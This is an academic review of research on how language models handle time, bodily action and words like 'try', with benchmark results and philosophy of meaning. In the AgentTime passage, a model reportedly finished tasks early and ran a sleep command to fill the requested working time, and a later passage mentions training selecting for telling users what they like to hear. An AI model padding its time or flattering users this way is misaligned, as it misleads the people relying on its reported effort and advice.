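Besides aspect, a reader has to work out how events relate in time. Many tests of this skill derive from a scheme that the computer scientist James Allen published in 1983. It lists thirteen possible relations between two stretches of time, such as "before", "overlaps" and "during". For example, engineers draw up the plans for a bridge before construction, and workers pour the concrete during it.

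These relations constrain one another. Together, the two statements about the bridge imply that the plans came before the concrete. A tester can therefore find contradictions in a model's answers without knowing the true order of events. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies Allen's scheme to events in narratives and combines it with checks of logical consistency.

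*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a 2023 comparison by Jain and others, which found that models were limited and inconsistent at ordering events and judging how long they take. Studies after that comparison reported considerably better performance when the question was explicitly about time. But a model could put every event of 2026 in the right order without knowing which had already happened.

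### Looking inside

Ma and Miyao argue that models represent the difference between "was building" and "built" internally but fail to use it. Their evidence comes from BERT, an older Google model that was not among the seven they tested. BERT's internal vectors, the lists of numbers it computes for each phrase, were slightly less similar for "was building" and "built" than for "was crossing" and "crossed". Yet the seven models made more errors about building than about crossing, the opposite of what one would expect if they were confusing the two forms.

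This evidence is weak because the correlation is based on only four classes of verb, and two phrases made of different words will have different vectors anyway. So the result doesn't show that even BERT represents whether an action was *completed*, and it doesn't establish what happens inside Llama or Qwen.

Earlier research on how models represent time focused on dates. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that a weighted sum of the numbers inside a Llama 2 model, with weights trained on examples with known dates, gave a fair estimate of when a historical figure died or when a film came out. So a model trained on text can build up something like a timeline, but that timeline doesn't show which point is the present.

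Another older result concerns the direction of text. Developers can also train a model backward, to predict each token from the ones after it:

P(w₁, …, wₖ) = P(wₖ) × P(wₖ₋₁ | wₖ) × … × P(w₁ | w₂, …, wₖ)

A text's probability can be calculated by multiplying the probability of each word given the words before it, or of each word given the words after it. Both products are equal, so a perfect predictor would do equally well in either direction. In 2024 Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler found that real models do slightly better forward. The difference must come from how hard each direction is to learn. It is weak evidence of whether models grasp past and future, because the order of words often differs from the order of events. For example, "She reached the far side after a lorry nearly hit her" mentions her arrival before the near miss.

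### A system that stops between messages

A language model computes only while it reads input or produces output, so it can't distinguish a ten-second pause from a ten-week one unless the software adds the time to the text. A hospital patient, by contrast, can use hunger and daylight to estimate how much time has passed.

Wang and colleagues propose that models use the length of text as a substitute clock:

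elapsed time = number of tokens × seconds per token

The number of tokens in a model's reply indicates fairly well how long the reply took to write. At 50 tokens a second, for example, a reply of 1,000 tokens takes 20 seconds. This method fails for the user's messages, because a user can paste in a whole report in a second or spend ten minutes on one line.

To test the idea, the researchers showed six models 300 pairs of chatbot replies and asked which reply had taken longer to generate. From the text alone, the models were right 67 to 92% of the time. The researchers then added the true token counts and false timestamps that made it appear the longer reply had taken less time. The correct answer was now the one the timestamps implied. Two small models got 13 and 16% right and two models of about 70 billion parameters got 40 and 49%, because length often influenced their answers. Two models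 trained to reason at length before answering got 94 and 99%.

So models do connect length with duration, and the better ones stop relying on length when they should. But this is still a task of *describing* time, because the model compares two written records and could do so just as well a year later.

The other two experiments come closer to testing how models handle time as it passes. When a user wrote that they were in a hurry, the models shortened their answers by an average of about 11% on common-sense questions, 8% on school mathematics and 6% on hard science, with little or no loss of accuracy. Wang and colleagues call this "temporal empathy", but the name overstates the result. People who ask for a quick answer usually want a brief one, and a model can learn that from text without learning how long its answers take.

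In a game called BombRush, a model had to find a hidden bomb on a grid of 64 squares before it exploded. Every 500 tokens of reasoning used up 5 seconds. Two of the four models wrote less and less as the deadline approached, one hardly changed, and one became briefer mainly after its first move. The game told the models how many seconds were left at every step, so the experiment measured how they used that information rather than whether they could keep track of time themselves.

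### When information goes stale

If a user asks a chatbot for the same share price twice, the chatbot can reuse the first figure after three seconds but should look it up again after three hours. A figure for the radius of the Earth would still be fine next year.

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, turned this into a test called TicToc. They produced 1,864 conversations and gave each one three versions, which differed only in how much time passed before the last question. At least five people judged whether the model should answer directly or use a tool, such as a search, to get fresh information. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases on which people clearly agreed. The score is the average of two rates:

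score = ½ × (share of stale cases in which the model checks + share of fresh cases in which it doesn't)

A model that always checks gets ½ × (100% + 0%) = 50%, and so does one that never checks or flips a coin.

Without timestamps, the best of the 18 models scored just over 55%, as expected, since nothing in the text showed how much time had passed. Even with the date and time on every message, no model scored above 65%. Most models just checked more often, whether or not the information was stale. Stating the length of the gap hardly helped, so the difficulty wasn't in subtracting one time from another. Models also checked more often in longer conversations, as if more messages meant more time had passed.

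The models had timestamps but mostly failed to consider time at all, so the problem is more than a missing clock. In the written reasoning of the Qwen3 models, words such as "time", "date" or "hour" appeared in at most 16% of cases. This doesn't look like a failure to understand what time means. A general reminder to be aware of the time did almost nothing. Detailed rules with examples clearly helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, but few other models.

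Cheng and colleagues had much more success with further training. They used direct preference optimization, which makes the response people prefer more probable than the one they reject. All the models they trained, none larger than 8 billion parameters, improved a great deal on scenarios that weren't in the training data. This matters for premise 4 because the models learned from recorded conversations and people's preferences, without interaction. The training did not include the consequences of acting on outdated information, such as trading on an old share price.

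### Knowing the date and ignoring it

The strongest models in TicToc date from 2025. A test from November 2026 shows that a version of the problem remains in newer models. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user, Mary, who books a medical check-up for 6 May. The assistant's notes include reminders to fast beforehand and go to bed early. On 5 June she returns to the conversation and asks how to plan her evening. The assistant should realize that the appointment has passed and that it doesn't know whether she went.

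They collected 940 responses to situations like this from five models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5. The models could call a clock and reliably did. They often noted in their reasoning that the date had passed, then told the user to prepare for the appointment anyway. Perry's professor gets up once he believes that the meeting starts *now*, but in these cases the models wrote down the equivalent belief and didn't act on it.

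The error disappeared when the input stated that the appointment date had passed. So the models could act on this fact when they read it, but often didn't when they had to work it out. The old notes may have caused the error, since they are full of advice about preparing, and such a text would naturally continue with more of it.

When models stopped treating the appointment as upcoming, they often made a new mistake and treated it as attended. Much as with the gazebo, they treated a planned event as having happened once its time had passed, probably again because of an expectation that plans succeed. A person who wrongly assumed that Mary had been to her check-up would be making a careless guess, but we wouldn't conclude that they didn't know what "appointment" means.

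### Giving a model a clock

If a clock is what's missing, does it have to resemble a bodily sense of time? *ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) compared writing the elapsed time in a small Qwen model's prompt with feeding it directly into the model's internal activity, without words.

For the wordless clock, they converted the number of elapsed seconds into 31 numbers, using waves of different lengths and a logarithm. At many points in the network, these numbers then adjusted the model's internal state h:

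h′ = h + α(γh + β)

Here γ and β depend on the elapsed time, and α controls how strongly the clock affects the model. Training starts with α = 0, so the clock has no effect at first.

The model had to choose among four actions in situations where the right choice depended on the time. For example, if ten minutes have passed since the start of a one-hour job, the model should wait, and after two hours it should collect the result.

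| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained, no elapsed time | 37% |
| Untrained, elapsed time in the prompt | 37% |
| Trained with the wordless clock | 93% |
| The same model, with the clock set to zero | 55% |
| The same model, with times from other examples | 33% |
| Trained with elapsed time in the prompt | 99% |

When the clock was wrong, the model usually chose the action that would have been right at the time the clock showed, so it was using the clock. But the model that read the time as ordinary text did better. At least for decisions like these, a written timestamp works as well as an internal clock if the model has learned to use the timestamp.

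The untrained model's 37% is harder to interpret. Adding the time to the prompt made no difference, which fits TicToc. But the test also has its own rules, such as which action comes first when a deadline and an expired file compete, and the untrained model had no way to learn them. Training also didn't produce a general understanding of waiting. The model with the wordless clock was trained on usage limits only alongside other constraints, and its accuracy fell to 51% when usage limits appeared alone. Siavoshian and colleagues stress that the model doesn't keep track of time on its own.

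### How long will this take?

A model can't learn how fast it works from text written before it existed. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) asked models how long tasks would take them, and their estimates for multi-step tasks were 5 to 10 times too high. A likely reason is that nearly all text about how long work takes describes people. A model can know exactly what "ten minutes" means and still not know its own speed. Its developers could tell it how many tokens it produces per second.

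Leading models of late 2026 can check a clock while they work. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, gave three of them 222 tasks, from exam questions to research projects, and asked them to work for a set time, between about a minute and 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs and was typically off by a factor of 1.2. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 did so in 4% of its runs and was typically off by a factor of 2.9. When asked to spend 16 times longer on the same task, Astra worked about 12 times longer and Fable only about twice as long. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, except on open-ended projects where there was always more to improve.

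Both models come from companies that train their systems by having them act, so acting doesn't by itself teach a model to manage its time. The models also still need a clock. When the researchers removed the information about time and asked how long a run had taken, Astra's typical error grew 2.5-fold and Fable's nearly doubled.

In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko examined, the model appeared to finish early and then ran a command that made it sleep until the time was up. Astra had been asked to *work* for the full period, so its punctuality in these runs met only part of the request. This doesn't show that it misunderstands "work", since people who know what the word means also stop early and wait for the day to end.

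## What people and models know about bodily action from words alone

People often write down whether somebody finished a job, but seldom how far the arm stretches to hand over a pen or what the standing leg does during a kick. If there are words that a reader who has never moved can't learn from text, they should include words for bodily action.

### Re-running the action

According to the embodied view of meaning, people understand "kick" partly by re-running a kick in the brain without moving the leg, which psychologists call embodied simulation. Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, give the example "Meghan served Michael the volleyball". A listener might use the motor system to simulate the serve, the perceptual system for the sights and sounds of the game, and the emotional system for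 the thrill. The idea goes back to at least 1874, when the physician Carl Wernicke, quoted by Trott, wrote that the concept of a bell consists of linked memories of how bells look, feel and sound.

A text-only model has no movements of its own to simulate. How much this matters depends on whether people's understanding relies on simulation or only produces it as a by-product. Trott points out that only the first possibility would be a serious problem for language models.

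The best-known evidence for simulation comes from experiments that Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak published in 2002. People judged whether sentences made sense and answered by moving a hand toward or away from the body. "Art handed you the pen" describes a movement toward you, and "You handed Art the pen" describes one away from you. People answered faster when their hand moved in the direction the sentence described. In the first experiment, with 35 participants, the effect was 155 milliseconds, about 9% of the average response time.

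Researchers at eighteen laboratories, including Glenberg and Kaschak, later repeated a variant of this experiment. They fixed their analysis in advance and used data from 1,278 people. Participants held down a key while they listened to a sentence. If the sentence made sense, they let go and pressed another key, either nearer to the body or farther away, depending on the color of a square on the screen. The table shows the average time native English speakers took to let go.

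| Movement in the sentence | Answer toward the body | Answer away from the body |
|---|---|---|
| Toward the listener | 1,928 ms | 1,929 ms |
| Away from the listener | 1,941 ms | 1,942 ms |

The average time is 1,935 milliseconds whether or not the directions match. None of the 18 laboratories found a reliable effect.

The consensus paper *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels* replies that the procedure was complicated and that the results from almost every laboratory have two peaks, as if some participants showed the effect and others the reverse. But the embodied view predicted faster answers when the directions match, so the reversed effect would need its own explanation. *Sentence-based mental simulations* cautions that even a real effect might come from the last few words, such as "to you", rather than from simulating what the sentence describes.

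Morey and colleagues conclude that their result weakens the evidence from experiments like this one but has no clear implications for other evidence, some of which concerns what people picture as they read. For example, after reading "He hammered the nail into the wall", people are quicker to confirm that the sentence mentioned a nail if they see a picture of a horizontal one. Trott replicated an experiment of this kind, and also mentions evidence that the amount of simulation varies with grammatical aspect, which would connect simulation with the difference between "was crossing" and "crossed". However, picturing a nail is more like seeing than like performing the action of hammering.

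Evidence from the brain bears more directly on movement. In a 2004 study, people who read words such as "lick", "pick" and "kick" showed brain activity fairly similar to the activity when they made the movements. Such images can't show whether understanding depends on this activity, so researchers have also looked at what happens when something disturbs it:

- In a 2003 study, patients whose brain damage had impaired their movement made more mistakes with action verbs, but not with nouns for visible things such as "tree". Patients with damage to visual areas showed the opposite pattern.
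- In a 2005 study, a magnetic pulse over the arm area of the motor cortex made people respond faster to arm words than to leg words. A pulse over the leg area did the reverse.
- In a 2013 study, tapping with the hands made it harder to remember words for arm actions, and tapping with the feet made it harder to remember words for leg actions.

Motor areas therefore seem to help people process action words. But in the first two studies, participants only had to decide whether a string of letters was a word, and the third tested memory. A patient who hesitates over whether "kick" is an English word may still know what a kick is. And even if people do need their motor areas to understand action words, another kind of system might not, unless understanding requires a body, as some philosophers hold.

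### Drying your feet with a shirt

It is easier to test in words whether someone knows what people can do with an object than whether they know what a movement is like. In 2000 Glenberg and David Robertson compared sentences such as "He used his shirt to dry his feet" and "He used his glasses to dry his feet". Few people have read either sentence before, but anyone who knows that cloth soaks up water and glass doesn't can tell that only the first would work. People distinguished between the two kinds of sentence, but Latent Semantic Analysis, a program that represents words as vectors based on which words occur in the same texts, did not.

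Glenberg's explanation, given in the workshop report *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (2022), is that people simulate the situation, so they can tell that a map can be used to fan a fire and a rock can't, whereas a language model has only information about which words tend to occur together.

Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*, repeated the test with three newer models. Google's BERT and the related RoBERTa failed to distinguish workable uses from unworkable ones. GPT-3 succeeded to some extent, but its predictions accounted for only a third of the effect on people's judgments. The title sounds more pessimistic than this result, because GPT-3 had learned something from text alone about shirts, glasses and wet feet that the older program had missed.

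Adak, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *TEXT2AFFORD*, tested models on fifteen kinds of affordance and found them weak on uncommon uses of objects. Models also trained on images were not reliably better.

Later tests made it harder to succeed by word association. In 2023 Eunice Yiu and colleagues asked how to draw a circle without a compass, given a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot and a stove. Most texts associate the ruler with the compass, but the teapot is the object that can be traced to make a circle. Adults chose correctly 96% of the time, children 85%, GPT-4 76% and GPT-3.5 59%. Yiu and colleagues took this as a sign that learning from text may not be enough for inventing tools. Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, object that nobody concludes children can't improvise, even though they trailed adults by more than GPT-4 trailed them.

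Gjerde and colleagues wrote 20 new problems, each with two tempting wrong answers. For example, someone who has to drive in a nail without a hammer should choose a saucepan over a screwdriver. The 100 human participants were right about 86% of the time. GPT-4o was right 85% of the time when the researchers told it to assess each object before choosing, but did 12 to 14 percentage points worse than people when it had to answer at once. In a second experiment, five extra objects made the task harder for both people and models, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still did well above chance. Showing pictures of the objects instead of naming them made little difference to people or GPT-4o, but Claude 3.5 did worse with pictures.

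About two thirds of the people said they solved the problems by visualizing them. GPT-4o has never handled an object, so people and the model probably reached similar scores in different ways. The similar scores count against the idea that only someone who has handled objects can work out new uses for them, but they aren't a clean test of text-only training, because GPT-4o also learned from images. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and models have improved a great deal since.

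Success on such a test can't show that a model understands tools as people do. Trott argues in *Language models and the ineffable* that if researchers can put both a problem and its answer into words, a system could in principle learn to solve it from words. A written test can reveal that a model doesn't know a saucepan is heavy enough to drive in a nail, but it can reveal that the model lacks a sense of the pan's weight in the hand only if that sense would affect the answers.

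### Ratings of the senses and the body

Another method is to ask people and models the same questions about thousands of words. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used two existing collections of human ratings. In one, 829 people had rated words on features such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine they are. In the other, 3,500 people had rated how much they experience what each word refers to through each of six senses, including the sense of the body's internal state, and through actions with five parts of the body, such as the hand or the torso.

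The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini these questions about roughly 4,400 words that were in both collections. The OpenAI models gave the reply that they had no body when asked how much they experienced things with the body, so the researchers asked how much *human beings* do. The ratings are therefore guesses about people.

They then checked whether a model agreed with an individual person less than two people agreed with each other. The table shows how many comparisons gave no evidence that the model agreed less.

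| Kind of feature | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensory, such as pleasantness | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

A second analysis looked at how the words relate to one another. Each word gets one number for each feature, so its motor ratings are a list of five numbers. The distance between words x and y is

d(x, y) = √(Σᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²)

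where i runs through the features. "Pasta" should be close to "noodles" and far from "roses", even though pasta and roses both smell. The researchers computed these distances for every pair of words and correlated each model's distances with each person's. For the OpenAI models, the correlation was about 0.02 lower for sensory features than for non-sensory ones, and about 0.2 lower again for motor features. For the Google models, sensory and motor features did equally badly, both about 0.23 below the non-sensory ones. So motor features clearly did worst only with the OpenAI models, although the commentary by Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, ranks them last in general.

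Training on images seemed to help. GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from pictures as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on features that people associate with sight. How closely a feature is tied to sight explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement across features, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of images, but a general improvement wouldn't obviously favor visual features.

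Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor motor results. People may describe movements less often than sights, so text would lack information about them. Or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body, in which case a model couldn't make full use of the information even if text contained it. These results don't show which explanation is right.

Their ratings from the OpenAI models date from 2023, and newer models give different results. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to rate 751 nouns on fourteen features. Five of the features were sensory, but only one, self-motion, was about movement. The table shows how closely some of the models' ratings correlated with people's, where 1 is perfect agreement.

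| Model | Sensory features | Self-motion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.33 | 0.69 |

On sensory features, the strongest models now rate words about as people do. Images don't seem essential for this, because the text-only Qwen3 8B did far better than Qwen3-VL 8B, which also takes images. Models are still weak at rating self-motion, and larger ones are not consistently better. But the lack of a body can't explain why Gemma 3 12B did so much better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, since neither has one. Perhaps the models interpret the question differently. Someone asked how strongly "ambulance" relates to self-motion might reasonably think of the vehicle, the crew or the patient.

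Chlapanis and colleagues also asked for whatever properties came to mind for abstract words. The models gave more word associations than people did and fewer properties related to inner states, which include motivation and will as well as emotion. In a second version, the researchers asked for five clues from which a partner could guess the word. In both versions, the correlation between any model and people was below 0.4, compared with over 0.9 between groups of people.

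The score measures whether a model chooses the same kinds of clue as people for the same words, not whether a partner could guess the word from the clues. So this result doesn't show that models lack agentive meaning, which includes motives and will. The researchers conclude that models show knowledge of such features when asked but don't bring them up as people do.

Training can close much of the gap in ratings without giving a model a body. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of some words and tested it on others. They compared distances between words, much as Xu and colleagues had, and the correlation with people rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training only on Dutch ratings of the senses also improved the model's ratings of movement in English, from 0.11 to 0.35.

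It isn't clear whether the model learned about bodies or about how people use a scale from 0 to 5. The second explanation fits the finding that the model's ratings hardly improved when the researchers trained it on the same kind of knowledge in the form of questions and answers. In either case, the model got what it had lacked from numbers that people had written down. Those people had bodies, but so did the people who wrote the rest of the training text.

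The ratings are also a poor guide to what a model knows about doing things. As a check, Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4 with another set of human ratings, about grasping, and found a correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.66 for ratings of how much people experience things through actions of the hand and arm. The two sets cover different words, so the comparison is rough. Still, whether a person can grasp a mug is a practical question with a fairly definite answer, unlike how much people experience "flower" through the torso. A model could do badly on the torso question and still be able to tell a nurse how to turn a patient in bed.

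### Knowing about sight without seeing

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) compares text-trained models with people born blind, who show how much someone can learn about an experience they have never had. They learn from language how animals look, and they agree with sighted people about most aspects of the animals' appearance. They agree least about color. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born with little or no sight represented colors much as sighted people do, so the gap seems to be in knowing which animal has which color rather than in understanding how colors relate to one another.

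Inference may explain part of this pattern. Someone who learns that a heron is a wading bird can work out that it has feathers, a beak and long legs, but not that it is gray. A blind person has to be told the color, and sighted people may not think to mention it. A text-only model has much the same problem with details of movement that it can't infer and that people rarely describe.

The closest parallel for bodily action is with people who have never been able to make the movements themselves. In 2016 the psychologists Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza reported eight experiments with people born with no arms or very short ones. Despite some variation, these participants could perceive, predict and remember other people's arm movements as efficiently as people with typical arms. Since they couldn't re-run the movements with arms of their own, this is evidence against the strong form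 of embodied simulation, at least for actions that people see. It is weaker evidence about learning from words, because the participants had been watching arms all their lives.

Blind people, too, have far more than words to learn from. They can stroke a cat, hear how high up a bird is singing and feel the size of a horse. They also know what it is like to find something out through a sense, which must help them understand "look" and "see". Someone who searches a drawer by touch and finds the scissors has done much of what a sighted person does by looking. So the comparison shows that people can learn about one missing sense from language when they have the other senses and a body that acts, whereas a text-only model has to learn about all the senses and bodily action from language alone.

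A person with lifelong paralysis is closer to a language model in one respect, since she has never kicked or carried anything. But she still decides what she wants, asks for it, and finds out whether she gets it. If her carer goes to fetch her a glass of water and comes back without it, she experiences a plan failing halfway. Her case can therefore help show whether people need to move to understand "kick". Because she is still an agent, it can't show whether people need to be agents to understand "try".

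## Whether grasping words for action requires being an agent

A woman with lifelong paralysis could have learned the word "try" from her own experience, because she has wanted things, asked for them and sometimes gone without. A text-only model has no such experience to learn from. Whether it can still grasp the word, in the sense of using it as someone who understands it would, depends on what it means to understand a word, and philosophers disagree about that. They mostly test their theories on people's names and words like "water", which are easier cases than "try", "choose" and "later".

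### Connections between ideas

*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) argues that meaning comes mainly from conceptual role, the way an idea relates to other ideas. Its example is a postage stamp. A country could make its stamps out of clear glass, and intelligent ants might use a smell instead of paper. No mental picture covers all these cases, but anyone who knows how stamps relate to paying, letters and delivery could recognize each as a stamp.

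The connections for "try" would include the fact that someone who tries to open a jar usually wants it open and does something she thinks might open it. She may fail, but if she managed to open it, she tried. "Choose" requires alternatives, so a diner who chose the soup could have had something else. "Later" puts events in order: if tea is later than lunch and lunch is later than the meeting, tea is later than the meeting.

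A text-only model can meet this condition. Piantadosi and Hill say that researchers can't tell from a model's training data whether it has, and have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. They compare language models with AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold's training data included no zinc ions, but it often arranges the parts of a protein correctly around the place where one belongs. A language model might similarly infer a goal that no writer mentions. On this theory, interaction training helps only if it improves the relations among the model's internal states. Piantadosi and Hill think it might, since they grant that experience of agency, together with surroundings like ours, may lead to the richest understanding.

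A lot depends on which of a thought's connections count as part of its meaning. The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes "short-armed" roles, which stay inside the head, from "long-armed" ones, which extend to perception and action. When a person thinks "I'll raise my hand now", the hand normally goes up. If this connection is part of what the thought means, a text-only model lacks part of the meaning. But people understand the thought "She'll raise her hand" even though it doesn't make anyone's hand go up. So even if long-armed roles count, agents have an advantage mainly with their own intentions and with instructions such as "Try the other door".

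### What makes an action succeed

Ramsey, who tied causal laws to rules for what to expect, also tied belief to action. He suggested that a chicken believes a kind of caterpillar to be poisonous if it avoids eating such caterpillars because of unpleasant experiences with them. Avoiding them is useful only if they *are* poisonous, and that gives the belief its content. J. T. Whyte developed the idea in 1990 under the name "success semantics". Roughly,

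a belief has the content *p* if and only if *p* is what guarantees that actions based on the belief succeed, whatever the believer wants.

Suppose a man sees his neighbor Ann fumbling at the front door and believes she is trying to get in. He opens the door if he wants to help her, and puts the chain on if he wants to keep her out. Both actions make sense only if Ann is trying to get in, so that is what he believes. The man has to be an agent to have this belief, but the belief is about Ann's trying, so he could have it even if he had always got what he wanted without effort.

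A text-only model fails this test. In training, its only output is a set of probabilities that change nothing, and "success" could mean at most that the right word came next. A model with interaction training can pass, since an assistant that works with files, for example, will do better if it can tell whether a user is trying to delete a folder or only to move it. So according to success semantics, understanding "try" requires some kind of action, but not a body or any particular experience of failing.

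### What an internal state is for

Other theories start from a state's function. Some neurons at the back of the brain respond to edges in what a person sees, and evolution favored them because detecting edges was useful. If one fires when there is no edge, it has failed to perform its function and so misrepresented the world. Smoke carries information about fire but has no function, so it can't misrepresent anything.

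The philosopher Patrick Butlin applied this approach to language models in 2021. GPT-3's function is to continue text in a probable way, so Butlin argued that it needs to represent only words, and that its correct answers to trivia questions are no evidence that it represents anything else. For example, it can output that Richard I was king before John if it represents that sentences to this effect are common. People also use GPT-3 to answer questions about the world, but on his view this doesn't make answering them its function, just as hammering in a nail with a shoe doesn't make hammering the function of shoes.

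A medical chatbot is different because its developers build it to recommend the right treatment, and whether it succeeds depends on the patient's skin, not just on words about skin. The same reasoning applies to "try". If the chatbot should recommend one thing to patients who have already tried resting their ankle and another to those who haven't, it needs an internal state whose function is to track this, but it doesn't need to have tried anything itself. Butlin adds that a chatbot can rely on people for the rest of a concept. If it calls a marker-pen drawing on someone's arm a tattoo, and changes its usage when the user corrects it, it is deferring to people who know the word better, as people often do with medical terms.

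Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, reach a similar conclusion by a more general route. They argue that for an internal state to be about something in the world, it must carry information about that thing, and evolution, learning or training must have selected it *because* it carries that information. Text carries information about the world because people who live in the world write it. Further training provides the selection when it rewards accurate answers, because it preserves the states that help the model produce them. In a 2026 summary of the paper, they also argue, more tentatively, that predicting text can sometimes be enough. A network that only predicts moves in a board game may develop states that track the pieces, because those states improve its predictions.

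The second condition is easier to meet for the radius of the Earth than for "try". Raters can look up the Earth's radius, but they usually can't find out whether a user tried to restart the router. If they reward a model for telling users "You've clearly tried everything", training may select a state that tracks what people like to hear.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's most useful thought experiment for the argument about agents is the sensorigraph, a brain implant that records everything a person perceives and every movement they make. A model trained to predict these recordings for millions of people would process signals from countless people who started across a road and had to turn back. Coelho Mollo and Millière think it would have far more information about the world and human action than a text-only model has, but it too would learn only from what others had done. The recordings therefore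 give it no relevant advantage over a text-only model if acting is what matters, and only an advantage of degree if information is what matters.

Adding a body doesn't automatically help either. On their view, a language model that passes commands to a robot through a separate controller doesn't grasp words for action any better just because the robot moves. Some recent robot systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, differ because they learn from images, words and movements together. Training preserves some of their internal states because those states help to choose actions that work.

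Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, objects that this makes too much depend on history. Suppose developers copy a text-only model and train the copy further for accuracy, but it is already so good that the training changes none of its parameters. According to Butlin, and on one of Coelho Mollo and Millière's arguments, the copy's words could then be about the world while the original's are not. Søgaard finds this absurd. A defender could reply that a perfectly forged banknote isn't money, even if nobody can tell it from a real one.

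The defender may well be right about what the words are *about*. But the two models would give the same answers to every question about who tried what, and they would do the same things if connected to the same robot. So the copy doesn't grasp "try" any better than the other model does. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a system can have internal states with content and still not understand language. Their theory, like Butlin's, can therefore show that a model's states are about trying without showing that the model grasps the word.

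### Borrowing words from other people

History also matters in the theory that *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) applies to language models. Suppose Luke, a student, has read just one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which says that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. Kurt Gödel actually proved this. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though his only belief about Peano fits Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would have said nothing about anybody, because they don't belong, as Luke does, to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

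A language model's training text has the same history. So if the model belongs to the community, its word "Peano" refers to Peano, whether or not it has ever perceived or done anything. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to know that it belongs. A speaker may also need to intend to use the word as others do, if only implicitly, as a small child does, and they leave open whether models can have such an intention. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) presses this point. Luke can intend to refer to Peano without knowing anything about him, so his case doesn't show that intentions are unnecessary.

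Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reply that such histories explain at best a narrow class of words, mainly names and words for natural kinds, like "water". They think that words like "democracy" and "love" trace back to concepts, and that "now" and "here" need a speaker who is at some place and time. "Try" is also a hard case, because English speakers have used it for many different attempts, and nobody could learn what those attempts have in common by tracing the word back to one of them.

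The objection about "now" is less convincing. When a recorded voice at a railway station announces that the train is now arriving, "now" refers to the time when the loudspeaker plays the recording, even though the recording may be years old and the loudspeaker can't track the time. A chatbot's "later" can similarly refer to a time after its reply. The loudspeaker example shows that a word can refer to a time even if the system producing it doesn't grasp the word, so the chatbot's use of "later" to refer to a time doesn't show that it grasps "later".

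Baggio and Murphy also see a problem with denying that models' words have anything to do with the world. If a model writes that Peano taught in Bologna, we want to be able to call this false. They suggest that the model's text can be *about* Peano, in the same sense as if a person had written it, even though the model doesn't refer to him. This is enough for checking a biography, but it doesn't settle whether the model understands what it writes.

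Mandelkern and Linzen end their paper with the imagined case of Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it and eventually writes "Get me out of here!" They use Izzy to show that an isolated speaker can refer to things outside, but his case also helps test what acting contributes. His training differs from training on text alone because the messages he sends affect what comes back. If nobody lets him out, he has tried and failed. This suggests that someone could learn "try" from his own attempts without ever moving or seeing anything but text. It doesn't suggest that he could learn the word without making any attempts.

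### Something to lose

According to the enactive view, which some cognitive scientists hold, all of these theories start in the wrong place. Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, say that language is something people do together, not a finished thing that data could capture. They draw on *Linguistic Bodies*, a 2018 book by Ezequiel Di Paolo, Elena Cuffari and Hanne De Jaegher. Their account has three conditions:

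- Embodiment: speakers have bodies, which give them reasons to talk and shared experiences to fall back on when words fail.
- Participation: speakers adjust to one another as they go along, including through tone, gesture and pauses.
- Precariousness: a living body constantly tends to break down and has to act to keep going. It gets hungry, for example, and looking for food makes it hungrier.

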